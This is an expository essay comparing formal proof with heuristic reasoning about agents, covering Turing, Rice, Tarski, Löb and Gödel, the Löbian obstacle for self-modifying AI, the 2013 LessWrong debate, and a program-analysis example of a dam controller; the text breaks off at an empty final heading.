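# Heuristic and formal-proof reasoning about the behaviour of agents, and whether the logical obstacles apply to both

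## Proof, heuristic argument and diagonal argument

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a company, a chess program or a robot. Anyone who deals with agents has to predict them, and an agent that makes plans also has to predict itself. One way to do this is to prove what the agent will do from a full description of it. The other is to make a good guess based on its past behaviour, a rule of thumb or a partial analysis of how it works.

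Between 1931 and 1955 Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Alan Turing, Henry Gordon Rice and Martin Löb proved theorems that limit what proof can establish about the behaviour of agents. Turing and Rice showed that no computer program correctly predicts the behaviour of every program. Gödel's and Löb's work implies that a consistent formal system rich enough to describe its own proofs cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. Yet people, who seldom prove anything, predict themselves and one another with some success. In 2013 AI safety researchers argued about whether the theorems also limit heuristic reasoning, because an AI system that rewrites its own program has to predict what the rewritten program will do.

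### Formal proof and heuristic reasoning

In a formal proof, every line is either a stated axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check the proof without understanding its subject. Most proofs that mathematicians publish are not written this way. *Proofs, Implications, and Models* distinguishes formal proofs from "social" ones, which people give in conversation and in articles, and whose standard of validity varies with the audience and the period. Philosophers who write about published proofs often relate the two kinds. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, for example, counts a proof as formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. In arguments about agents, "proof" means the formal kind, since a machine would do the proving and the checking.

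Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe such a checker as a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true" for a valid proof, "false" for a valid disproof, and a question mark for anything else. The question mark carries no information about the statement, so a claim with many suggestive arguments behind it gets the same output as a claim nobody has looked at. But as long as the axioms stand, no later argument can overturn a valid proof.

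Heuristic reasoning is any fallible way of reaching a best guess. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) trace the word to the Greek for finding out or discovering. They cite the mathematician George Polya's distinction between heuristics, which are needed to find a proof, and analysis, which is needed to check it. One of their own examples is a dog that catches a Frisbee by keeping a constant optical angle between itself and the disc, without calculating the disc's flight. Heuristic reasoning includes rules of thumb like this one, as well as track records and simulations.

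A heuristic argument is a deduction from a thing's structure to an estimate. It is narrower than heuristic reasoning in general, and the two are often confused. It resembles a proof, but it fills gaps with default assumptions and can be revised.

### An estimate without a proof: the twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A heuristic argument can estimate how many such pairs there are below a large number N. By the prime number theorem, a whole number picked at random from those up to N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of the number 2 greater than it. The probability that both are prime depends on how the two events are related, which is extraordinarily hard to calculate. Christiano and colleagues, following an earlier presentation by the mathematician Terence Tao, therefore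 make a default assumption called the presumption of independence, under which they multiply the probabilities of two events when nothing is known about how the events are related. This gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² for each candidate pair, and so about N/(ln N)² pairs in all.

For N equal to one million, the formula gives roughly 5,200 pairs. The estimate then improves as people notice connections between x and x + 2. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, while similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and the other odd primes lower that chance. Together these effects multiply the estimate by about 1.32, to roughly 6,900. Allowing for the gradual fall in the density of primes up to N raises it to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

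The presumption of independence also gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, a conjecture that was unproved when Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper.

The same reasoning, applied unchanged to the pairs x and x + 1, gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of neighbouring primes, and infinitely many with probability 1. In fact there is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring integers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

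Christiano and colleagues use the two cases to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. Their method predicts about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, so finding none or several would not be surprising. There are four, which is on the high side. The second, which they call defeasibility, is the possibility that a consideration nobody has noticed yet will change the estimate completely. The calculated probability covers only chance. For neighbouring primes, the calculation assigned certainty to a false conclusion, and nothing in it indicated the error.

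A proof that there are infinitely many twin primes would have to rule out every unnoticed connection between x and x + 2. The heuristic argument accounts only for the connections someone has found, so it is much easier to find. Christiano and colleagues guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of a rough sample of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. They were judging their own arguments, and they ask readers not to take the figure too seriously.

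The method applies to programs as well as primes. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and we can ask whether any 256-bit input makes every output bit zero. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, far too many to try. But if the output bits behave like independent fair coins, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. We can calculate this without running the function, which distinguishes a heuristic argument from an experiment or a simulation, though those also count as heuristic reasoning in the wide sense. Whether a machine could weigh such arguments as reliably as it checks proofs is an open problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes the hoped-for program, a heuristic estimator, as a kind of generalised proof checker.

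### A diagonal argument in full

A diagonal argument is a proof that a method fails in at least one case. It constructs a case that refers to the method's own output and does the opposite. The standard example is the modern version of Turing's 1936 argument about halting.

Suppose someone claims to have a program H that predicts whether other programs will eventually stop or run forever. H takes the text of a program p and an input x for p. H always finishes, and it prints "halts" if p eventually stops on x and "runs forever" if p does not.

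Given H, a programmer can easily write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program p as input. D first runs H on p, with p's own text as the input x. If H prints "halts", D loops forever. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

Suppose D receives its own text as input. If H prints "halts" for this case, D goes into its loop and never stops, so H is wrong. If H prints "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong again. H has no other possible output, so no program H can do what its maker claimed.

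The diagonal argument is named after the diagonal of a table that lists all programs down the side and their texts, in the same order, along the top. Each cell records whether that program halts on that text, so the diagonal cells record whether each program halts on its own text. D's row would have to differ from every program's row at that program's diagonal cell. Since D is itself one of the programs, its row would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

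The argument applies to any program H that always finishes with a definite prediction, however it works. H might look for formal proofs, run p for a billion steps and then guess, or feed the text to a neural network. The conclusion is only that each H is wrong about some program D, and H may still be right about every program that anyone cares about. Its maker can even add the correct result for D by hand, but this makes a new program H′, which is wrong about some new program D′.

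D also illustrates the mistake about neighbouring primes. A heuristic argument that treated H's prediction and D's behaviour as unrelated would leave out the perfect negative correlation between them.

A variation on the argument applies to proof instead of prediction. Let S be a formal system that proves only truths, and let H go through all the derivations in S in turn until it finds a proof that p halts on x or a proof that p runs forever on x. Build D from this H as before, and run D on its own text. H cannot find a proof that D halts, because D would then loop and S would have proved a falsehood. H also cannot find a proof that D runs forever, because D would then halt. So H searches forever, and D runs forever waiting for H. The statement that D runs forever on its own text is therefore true, but S cannot prove it.

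Anyone who trusts S can see that D runs forever, but the reasoning depends on the premise that S proves only truths. If S could prove that premise, it could prove by the same steps that D runs forever. H would then find the proof and D would stop, so S would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove that it does. This argument contains most of the proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

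### Rice's theorem and Tarski's theorem

In 1953, Rice extended Turing's result from halting to behaviour in general. Let f_p be the function that program p computes, meaning the output, if any, that p gives for each input. Let P be a property that some of these functions have and others lack, such as "gives the output 7 for at least one input". Rice's theorem is that no program correctly decides, for every program p, whether f_p has P. Equivalently, the set {p : f_p ∈ P} is undecidable.

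The proof turns any decider for P into a decider for halting. Assume that a program that never halts lacks P (if it has P, use the opposite property), and pick some program q that has P. To find out whether p halts on x, we write a program r that first runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs q on its own input. If p halts on x, r behaves like q and so has P; otherwise r never halts and so lacks P. A program that could always decide whether r has P could therefore always decide whether p halts on x, and Turing showed that no program can.

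For an agent that is a program, P might be "never deletes the user's files". Rice's theorem rules out a method that can decide, for every possible agent, whether P holds, but it does not rule out one that works for a particular agent or for a large and useful family of agents.

Tarski's theorem, from the 1930s, is about truth. Logicians give each sentence φ of arithmetic a code number, written ⌜φ⌝, so that formulas about numbers can serve as formulas about sentences. By a result called the diagonal lemma, for every formula F(x) there is a sentence ψ for which the system proves

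ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

In effect ψ attributes the property F to itself. Tarski's theorem is that no formula T(x) of arithmetic defines truth in arithmetic, meaning that no T satisfies T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. If such a T existed, the lemma would give a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), a formal analogue of "this sentence is false". Combining this with T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ gives T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction.

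Provability is different. A machine can check derivations, so "S proves φ" does have a formula in arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate it as □φ.

### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Since arithmetic has no truth formula, S has no single sentence with the meaning "everything S proves is true". The nearest substitute is a list with one entry for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ ("if S proves φ, then φ").

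Someone who trusts S believes the whole list. Löb's theorem, from 1955, settles which entries S itself can prove. In symbols, with ⊢ for "S proves":

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, S proves "if S proves φ, then φ" only when it proves φ itself. Suppose φ is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then S proves "if S proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture.

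The theorem holds for any system with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic for □ to obey three rules. If S proves φ, it also proves □φ. If S proves that φ implies χ and proves φ, it proves χ, and S can prove this fact about itself: ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). And ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The proof is short, and it too is a diagonal argument. Assume ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ with ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Then:

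1. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the left-to-right half of the equivalence and the first two rules.
2. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 1 and the second rule.
3. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from line 2 and the third rule.
4. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. ⊢ ψ, from line 4 and the right-to-left half of the equivalence.
6. ⊢ □ψ, from line 5 and the first rule.
7. ⊢ φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second theorem, from 1931, is older than Löb's theorem but follows from it in a few lines. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "S is consistent" means that S does not prove ⊥, in symbols ¬□⊥. Gödel's theorem is that if S is consistent, S does not prove ¬□⊥. Suppose S does prove ¬□⊥. In ordinary logic ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so S also proves □⊥ → ⊥. This is Löb's assumption with ⊥ in place of φ, so S proves ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent.

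Since □⊥ → ⊥ is on the list, no consistent S of this kind proves the whole list. Adding the missing sentence as an axiom gives a new system, S + ¬□⊥, which proves that S is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency.

### Two limits

The limit on prediction, from Turing and Rice, is that no computable method correctly predicts the behaviour of every program. The limit on self-trust, from Gödel and Löb, is that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. These are separate results, but they are easy to confuse because both proofs use self-reference.

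A method can avoid the limit on prediction by handling only a restricted class of programs. For example, a program that runs in a fixed amount of memory and receives no input after it starts has only finitely many states. Running it until it either stops or repeats a state decides whether it halts, because a program that repeats a state will loop forever. This works for every program in the class, though it may be slow. Restricting the class of programs does not help with self-trust. A system that proves theorems only about easy programs still cannot prove its own soundness if it meets Löb's conditions, because the statement it cannot prove is about the system itself. The consequence for an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to build a successor that does the same is called the Löbian obstacle.

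### How the question arose in 2013

In late 2013, Luke Muehlhauser posted *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* on the forum LessWrong, asking why some ideas had arrived decades after the tools needed to develop them. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his examples was a recent result by Paul Christiano and others at a MIRI workshop, on a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

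Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had published on the verification of stochastic systems, replied that MIRI had oversold the result. He said the usual case for it was that Löb's theorem makes it hard for purely logical systems to reason about their own future behaviour, so a probabilistic language might do better. He thought this too abstract. People, he said, seem perfectly capable of predicting their own future behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and he had yet to see an argument for why AI systems should be different. He added that researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about programs, although the question is undecidable in theory.

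Another commenter explained the human case by saying that people use heuristic methods rather than formal proofs, and that these methods often fail. The commenter added that people do not even allow properly for the effect of a different emotional state, and that no one has yet had to predict the results of a radical rewrite of their own mind.

Steinhardt did not think this refuted his example. He replied that people have some way of reasoning at least somewhat reliably about themselves and others, whether or not they prove things. He argued that the distinction between heuristics and proofs would not explain why AI should be different, since "many of the logical obstacles carry over to the heuristic case". To the extent that they do not, he thought the difference was important and worth grappling with.

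He left the inference unstated, but it seems to be that if an obstacle does carry over, people manage despite it, so machines might too. If it does not carry over, he seems to have meant that a machine might avoid it by reasoning more as people do, and that someone should find out why that works. He did not say which obstacles he had in mind. He was plainly right about the limit on prediction, at least where a heuristic is a program that gives definite predictions, since Turing's H can be such a heuristic. It is far less clear whether he was right about the limit on self-trust. Löb's proof needs a □ that obeys three exact rules, and there is no obvious counterpart to □ in the reasoning of a person who is 90% sure of something.

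Christiano defended his result by arguing that nobody yet had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", even if people manage to reason this way in practice. In the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, Benja Fallenstein, who worked with MIRI, called the program-analysis example "pretty terrible". Fallenstein objected that MIRI was worried about Löb's theorem, which would prevent an AI system from approving even a trivial change to itself on the ground that the changed version would act only on proofs. The example was instead about undecidability, and MIRI had never been worried that some safe programs escape every decision method. Fallenstein conceded that ordinary human reasoning should not run into Löb's theorem at all, but doubted that it could ever give enough confidence for a mind that meant to rewrite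 itself a billion times.

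## The view that the logical obstacles reach every reasoner

Some of the people who worked on the Löbian obstacle saw it as one clear case of a wider problem affecting any reasoner that has to rely on its own reasoning. They studied formal logic first because the difficulty can be derived exactly there. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the obstacle in a 2013 draft paper for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They say an agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. An AI system that rewrites its own program is in effect building such a successor.

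### Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot approve its own kind

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. It takes an action only after finding a proof, in a formal system S, that the action is good, meaning that the water stays below the top of the dam. The program can replace itself with a successor that has the same rule and the same S but searches for proofs twice as fast. Replacing itself is also an action, so the program first needs a proof that doing so is good. Since the successor will make all later decisions, the program has to prove that whatever the successor does will be good.

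Write Takes(b) for "the successor takes action b" and Good(b) for "b is good". The obvious argument has three steps:

1. ⊢ Takes(b) → □Good(b). The successor takes b only if S proves that b is good. The program can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. ⊢ □Good(b) → Good(b). If S proves that b is good, then b is good.
3. ⊢ Takes(b) → Good(b), from steps 1 and 2.

The problem is step 2, which has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, S proves a statement of this form only if it proves φ itself, so the program can prove step 2 only for actions that S already proves to be good. It could perhaps find those proofs for a few actions that it can foresee. But the successor will face floods that nobody has forecast, and the reason to build it is that it will find proofs the present program has no time to find.

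If the successor takes b whenever S proves that b is good, then Takes(b) and □Good(b) are equivalent. Step 3 therefore restates step 2, so no argument can establish step 3 without also establishing step 2.

The program's designers would accept step 2. In the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein points out that we trust proofs in whatever system the AI uses, since otherwise we would have given it a different one. It seems reasonable for the AI to trust them too, but Löb's theorem prevents this.

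### A weaker system in each generation

The program can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let S₁ be S₀ with every statement of the form "if S₀ proves φ, then φ" added as an axiom. A program that uses S₁ has step 2 as an axiom for any successor that uses S₀, but not for one that uses S₁. S₂ adds the corresponding axioms for S₁, S₃ adds them for S₂, and so on. An agent that starts with S₅ can hand over to one that uses S₄, but after five such handovers the agent in charge uses S₀ and cannot approve a successor that also uses S₀.

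Starting with a higher number postpones the end, but every generation still loses some axioms, even when the change is trivial. By this argument, an agent with S₅ could not approve a copy of itself that differed only in the name of one variable, unless the copy used S₄.

Adding the axiom □φ → φ to S for every φ, where □φ means that φ is provable in S with the new axioms included, would make S inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

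Under a weaker rule, the program would only have to prove that its successor does at least as well as itself. It could then approve the renamed variable by showing that the two versions behave identically. The proof is much harder when the successor makes different and better decisions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a rule of this general kind, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered underspecified.

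Their paper gives technical ways for agents that use logic to avoid the obstacle, though they thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. For agents that use probabilities, they offered a "very crude" extension and left the main problem unsolved. One reason they gave was a difficulty that logical agents do not have. Probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic, meaning that new information can undo a conclusion. If the dam's successor has a valid proof that an action is good, nothing else that its predecessor knows can undo the proof. But if the successor finds the action 95% likely to be good, its predecessor may have information that would lower the figure to 40%.

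The logical obstacles may also apply to agents that never rewrite themselves. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one participant argued that the essential point was having an agent that can examine itself and conclude that it will make better decisions as new evidence comes in, whether or not it modifies itself. On this argument, an agent that gathers information because it expects to use it well is relying on the reasoning of its future self, as is a person who puts off a decision until tomorrow. If the obstacles apply to every agent of this kind, they apply to nearly everything we would call an agent.

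Another commenter thought the model was too arbitrary to be useful. They argued that one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions, and that with so many candidates, work on any single one would probably be irrelevant. A defender of the paper replied that even a wrong formal model lets people say exactly what it fails to do. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't show that the obstacle exists outside the model.

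### Trust and undecidability

In the 2013 exchange, Fallenstein objected that Steinhardt had answered a worry about trust with an example about undecidability. Steinhardt then suggested that an AI could require a safety proof for each proposed change to itself. The AI would have to reject some changes that are safe but not provably safe, but he did not think this would restrict it much. Fallenstein replied that this was exactly where MIRI's work started.

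An agent that designs its own successor can choose one that is easy to analyse, but however simple the successor is, the agent still lacks step 2.

Fallenstein also thought that Steinhardt's proposal depended on the same step. The proposal sounds safe to us because we assume that a change with a safety proof is safe. We make that inference about the first AI, but the first AI cannot make it about the second.

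A reasoner that can check each successor in detail doesn't need such a general inference. But Fallenstein imagined the millionth AI in a series, designed by a much cleverer machine on principles that the series' original makers do not understand. Nobody at the start can check that design. They can only argue that the millionth AI is safe because the one before it builds only safe AIs, which is so because of the one before that, and so on back to the first. The first AI needs this argument too, since it isn't clever enough to understand the millionth either. I think this is the best reason for taking the obstacle seriously, because anyone who appoints a cleverer successor has to trust its reasoning in general, without being able to follow every step.

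### One construction behind several theorems

Fallenstein expected any practical AI to be uncertain about many things and to reason with probabilities, rather than prove that its actions would turn out well. In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein gave two reasons why the work on logic might still matter. First, a long series of rewrites requires extreme confidence at each step. Second, Löb's theorem is only one of many diagonal arguments, alongside Tarski's theorem, Turing's halting problem, Russell's paradox and Cantor's proof that infinite sets can differ in size.

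Cantor's argument is the oldest and simplest of these. If someone claims to have a list of all sets of whole numbers, we can make a table in which row n has "yes" in column m if the nth set contains m, and "no" otherwise. Reversing every answer on the diagonal gives a set that contains n exactly when the nth set does not, so it is not on the list.

The other arguments reverse a diagonal too. In Russell's paradox, the table covers all sets, and the reversed diagonal is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Turing's program D reverses the diagonal of a table of programs, and Tarski's sentence λ reverses the diagonal of a table showing which formulas are true of which code numbers. Löb's sentence ψ, which is equivalent to □ψ → φ, is a less obvious case, but it is also a reversal if φ is false, because □ψ → φ then amounts to ¬□ψ.

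Apart from Löb's, none of these arguments is about proof, and Turing's already covers heuristic predictors.

Fallenstein said that similar arguments apply to "simple-minded ways of doing probabilistic reasoning", without giving an example, but it is easy to construct one. Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner gives to φ, and suppose that the reasoner always knows its own probabilities exactly. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ for which

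ψ ↔ P(⌜ψ⌝) < ½.

If the reasoner gives ψ a probability of 0.3, it knows that this is below ½, so it should be certain that ψ is true. If it gives ψ a probability of 0.8, it should be certain that ψ is false. Every other value fails in the same way.

This shows that replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically remove the problem. But the contradiction requires exact self-knowledge, so a probabilistic reasoner with only approximate knowledge of its own probabilities can avoid it. Similarity between proofs is also weak evidence that a theorem carries over, since each theorem has its own conditions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. They add that he did not show that such agents would tile.

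### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

A more recent result does not require the system to use proofs at all. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the FORC 2026 conference, consider any AI system A that a computer can run, such as a language model. Given a problem, A either answers or abstains. They define three properties:

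- A is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes, but any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
- A is trusted by a group of people if each of them assumes that A is accurate. The grounds for the assumption do not matter.
- A is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

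Their theorem is that no system has all three properties. If A is accurate and trusted, the people who trust it can provably solve some problem that A cannot.

The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, here called G, that takes as input a program P and a trace T, which is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A examining P. G checks that T is a genuine record and that it ends with the verdict "P stops on every input". If the check fails, G stops. Otherwise, it runs P on (P, T) and returns something different from P's output.

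If A is accurate, G stops on every input, because the check always finishes and G runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops.

But if A is accurate, it can never reach this conclusion about G. Suppose it did, and let T* be the record. Given the pair (G, T*), G finds the record valid, runs itself on the same pair, and must return something different from its own output. No program that halts can do that, so A's conclusion was false and A is not accurate.

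Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this reasoning to give a short proof that G always stops. As in the proof of Gödel's second theorem, people outside the system can use a premise that the system itself cannot safely use. Retraining A to handle G does not help, just as correcting H by hand for D did not help.

A version of the theorem covers finite problems, which Turing's result doesn't cover. Panigrahy and Sharan describe, for any time limit T, a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A answers no, the program stops at once; otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A therefore can't give the correct answer, which is no, until nearly T steps have passed. Someone who trusts A can prove the same answer in a few lines, however large T is.

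Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing for the general superiority of human reasoning, and that their aim differs from that of the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Lucas and Penrose made an argument that may sound similar, that people can see mathematical truths that no machine can prove. A standard objection to it is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan's proof would also apply to a person whose reasoning a computer could reproduce. If that person never made a false claim, and a friend assumed this, the friend could certify a program that the person could not. Read this way, the theorem supports the view that the obstacles reach every reasoner, provided that the reasoner is accurate.

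### What happens when the reasoner can be wrong

The proviso matters because people and language models often make false claims. Suppose that A is right about 999,999 programs in every million. Then nothing prevents it from concluding that G always stops. That conclusion would be false, because G would run itself on (G, T*) endlessly, but A already makes occasional mistakes and this could be one of them.

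If A sometimes errs, the people who trust it can no longer rely on their short proof either, because its premise that A never errs is false. They cannot replace that premise with the assumption that A is nearly always right, since a single false verdict about some other program P can make G run forever. The gap between A and the people who trust it therefore depends on A being perfectly accurate, and only the limit on prediction still applies when A is fallible.

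Panigrahy and Sharan try to relax the definition by replacing accuracy with a form of calibration. Let p be the probability that A, which may behave randomly, answers "halts" when given a program. Whenever p is above zero, they require the program's actual probability of halting to be within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own text many times to estimate whether p is above or below ½. The program loops forever if p seems to be above ½ and halts if p seems to be below ½.

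The program halts at most 1% of the time if p is above ½, and at least 99% of the time if p is below ½. If p is exactly ½, the test usually never finishes, so the program halts at most 10% of the time. Every nonzero value of p breaks the requirement. A calibrated A therefore never answers "halts", although the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be nearly right about every program. This is much stricter than calibration in the usual sense, which concerns frequencies over many cases. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and one badly misjudged day hardly affects her record. A reasoner could likewise fail on their program and still be well calibrated, so the result does not extend the three-way conflict to ordinary fallible reasoners.

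They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that problems that refer to the system solving them may become plausible for general-purpose AI.

### Does trust require a proof?

For Panigrahy and Sharan, trusting a system means assuming that it is accurate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent must meet a higher standard for trust, which the LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes as formally proving that another agent's conclusions will be true. The post's author accepts Löb's theorem and the proofs in the tiling paper, but objects to this notion of trust.

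The author argued that any agent that applies logic to the world must already believe that the logic gives true results there. The agent can't prove this within the logic, because the belief is about how the logic's symbols correspond to the world, but it needs the belief to act on its own proofs. Once it has the belief, it can accept a proof in the same logic from anyone, including a subordinate or its own later self. The author added that an agent that doesn't trust itself would waste time second-guessing its own actions, so a definition of trust that leads to this must be bad.

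Abram Demski argued in the comments that if an agent uses a logic L and also believes that L is sound, its full reasoning amounts to a stronger system, L′. It can trust agents that use only L, but it cannot trust an agent that, like itself, also relies on the belief that L is sound. The author answered that both agents could hold this belief while accepting only proofs in L. Demski thought that the obstacle then returned. If the first agent decides only by proofs in L, it cannot approve the second, and if it decides by L′, it is handing control to an agent weaker than itself.

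Demski repeatedly asked what the proposed agent would do differently. The author said that its reasoning would not change, and that whether a subordinate acts properly on its proofs was a separate problem. Demski took solving the obstacle to mean that the agent could decide to delegate. He later conceded that he had stubbornly insisted on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, and noted that the original paper says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one.

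The objection does show that the demand for proof is a design choice. People rely on their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound, and a designer could let a machine do the same by adding a rule that it may approve any successor with exactly the same rules as itself. Such an agent could begin an endless series of successors, each with the same axioms as the last. But the approval would depend on the designer's judgement, and the extra rule would not help the agent judge a successor that reasoned differently, as an improved one probably would.

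## The view that the obstacles seldom affect fallible reasoning

Steinhardt and Christiano accepted the theorems but doubted that they matter much for reasoners that sometimes make mistakes. Steinhardt pointed to people, who predict behaviour without proofs, and to software tools that prove facts about programs every day. Christiano argued that a sensible agent trusts itself for the same reasons it trusts a wise colleague, and that such trust does not satisfy the assumption of Löb's theorem.

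### Steinhardt's dilemma

Steinhardt's comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* amount to an argument that a logical obstacle gives no reason to expect a machine to do worse than a person. If the obstacle applies to heuristic reasoning, people succeed in spite of it, so it allows at least that much success. If it does not apply, a machine can avoid it by reasoning heuristically.

The limit on prediction belongs to the first case. Someone who predicts what her friends will do from their habits would fail if a friend always found out the prediction and did the opposite, but this is rare. The limit on self-trust seems to belong to the second case, and Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning should not run into it.

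Christiano took Steinhardt to be arguing that a problem cannot be important if people already solve it. Steinhardt agreed that this would be a bad argument and said he had instead meant that human reasoning looks so far from running into trouble with Gödel or Löb that their theorems seem an abstruse place to start. Fallenstein then asked whether he expected some form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to logic, to escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt said this was essentially his view, though he would want to add some hedges.

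The dilemma does not show that such reasoning would be safe enough. Whatever success people have in predicting one another comes from dealing with minds much like their own, and nobody has yet replaced their own brain with a new design. In the second case, a machine that gives up proof also loses the assurance that no later argument will overturn its conclusion.

A participant in a related discussion concluded from similar premises that AI developers will either never need to overcome the Löbian obstacle or overcome it in the ordinary course of building systems that work. Another participant replied that people might build powerful systems by trial and error without understanding how those systems reason. The systems would then work, but nobody could predict their behaviour with much confidence.

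### A successor that is easy to analyse

Steinhardt's other example was program analysis, the field that builds tools for proving facts about software. A program analyser takes a program and a specification, such as "never reads memory before allocating it". It can report that the program meets the specification, with a proof, or that it does not, with a counterexample. It can also return "unsure", because Rice's theorem rules out an analyser that decides every case correctly. An AI that gets "unsure" for a proposed change can drop that change and try a different one, so the practical question is how often the analyser returns that result.

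Steinhardt also overstated the case by claiming that undecidability does not really come up in practice. A commenter who knew the field replied that Rice's theorem is the biggest obstacle its researchers have to work around. They usually design algorithms, and sometimes entire programming languages, that exclude the undecidable cases from the start. But this supports Steinhardt's main point, that a designer can stay within a class of programs that the available tools can handle.

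He gave a concrete case. A program keeps a description of the world and a number called its utility, and it repeatedly calls a procedure, chooseAction, to decide what to do. Someone proposes to replace this procedure with another, chooseAction2. One possible requirement is that the new version eventually does better and stays ahead:

there is an N such that utility₂(n) > utility(n) for every n > N,

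where n counts the steps and utility₂ is the utility of the new version.

Steinhardt suspected that no method could decide this for every possible replacement, and Fallenstein proved it. Suppose a method could, and let f be a replacement that meets the requirement. We can then write a chooseAction2 that first applies the method to itself. If the method returns that chooseAction2 meets the requirement, chooseAction2 acts exactly like the old procedure, so the two utilities are equal and the requirement fails. If the method returns that it does not, chooseAction2 acts like f and meets the requirement.

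An AI looking for a better procedure doesn't need to consider this one. Steinhardt proposed that it choose replacements it can analyse with a finite diagram. The AI divides all the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and draws an arrow from one piece to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. A computer can then easily decide which pieces can be reached by following the arrows.

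The dam can serve as an illustration. Suppose that it is 10 metres high, that the river raises the water by anything from 0 to 1 metre an hour, and that open gates lower it by 2 metres an hour. A proposed controller keeps the gates shut while the water is below 7 metres and opens them from 7 metres upwards. Above 9 metres, however, the pressure jams the gates shut. Four pieces are enough:

| Piece | Water level | Gates | Possible pieces an hour later |
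|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 7 m | shut | low, middle |
| Middle | 7 m to 9 m | open | low, middle |
| High | above 9 m, up to 10 m | jammed shut | high, over |
| Over | above 10 m | jammed shut | over |

From the low piece, the water can rise by at most 1 metre, which leaves it below 8 metres. From the middle piece, it falls by between 1 and 2 metres, so it ends up between 5 and 8 metres. Water that starts low therefore stays in the low and middle pieces for ever. The table covers all of the infinitely many possible water levels and sequences of rainfall, provided that the figures for the river and the gates are right.

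The result depends on how we divide the water levels into pieces. If we merge "middle" and "high" into a single piece from 7 to 10 metres, this piece includes levels at which the gates jam, so it needs an arrow to "over". The low piece has an arrow to the merged one, so the diagram now shows a path from low water to a flood. No real sequence of rainfall follows that path, but the analyser cannot rule it out and reports an inconclusive result. Specialists call this an over-approximation, because the arrows allow everything the program can do and some things it cannot. Such an analysis never approves an unsafe controller, though it may reject some safe ones.

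### From one successor to a long chain

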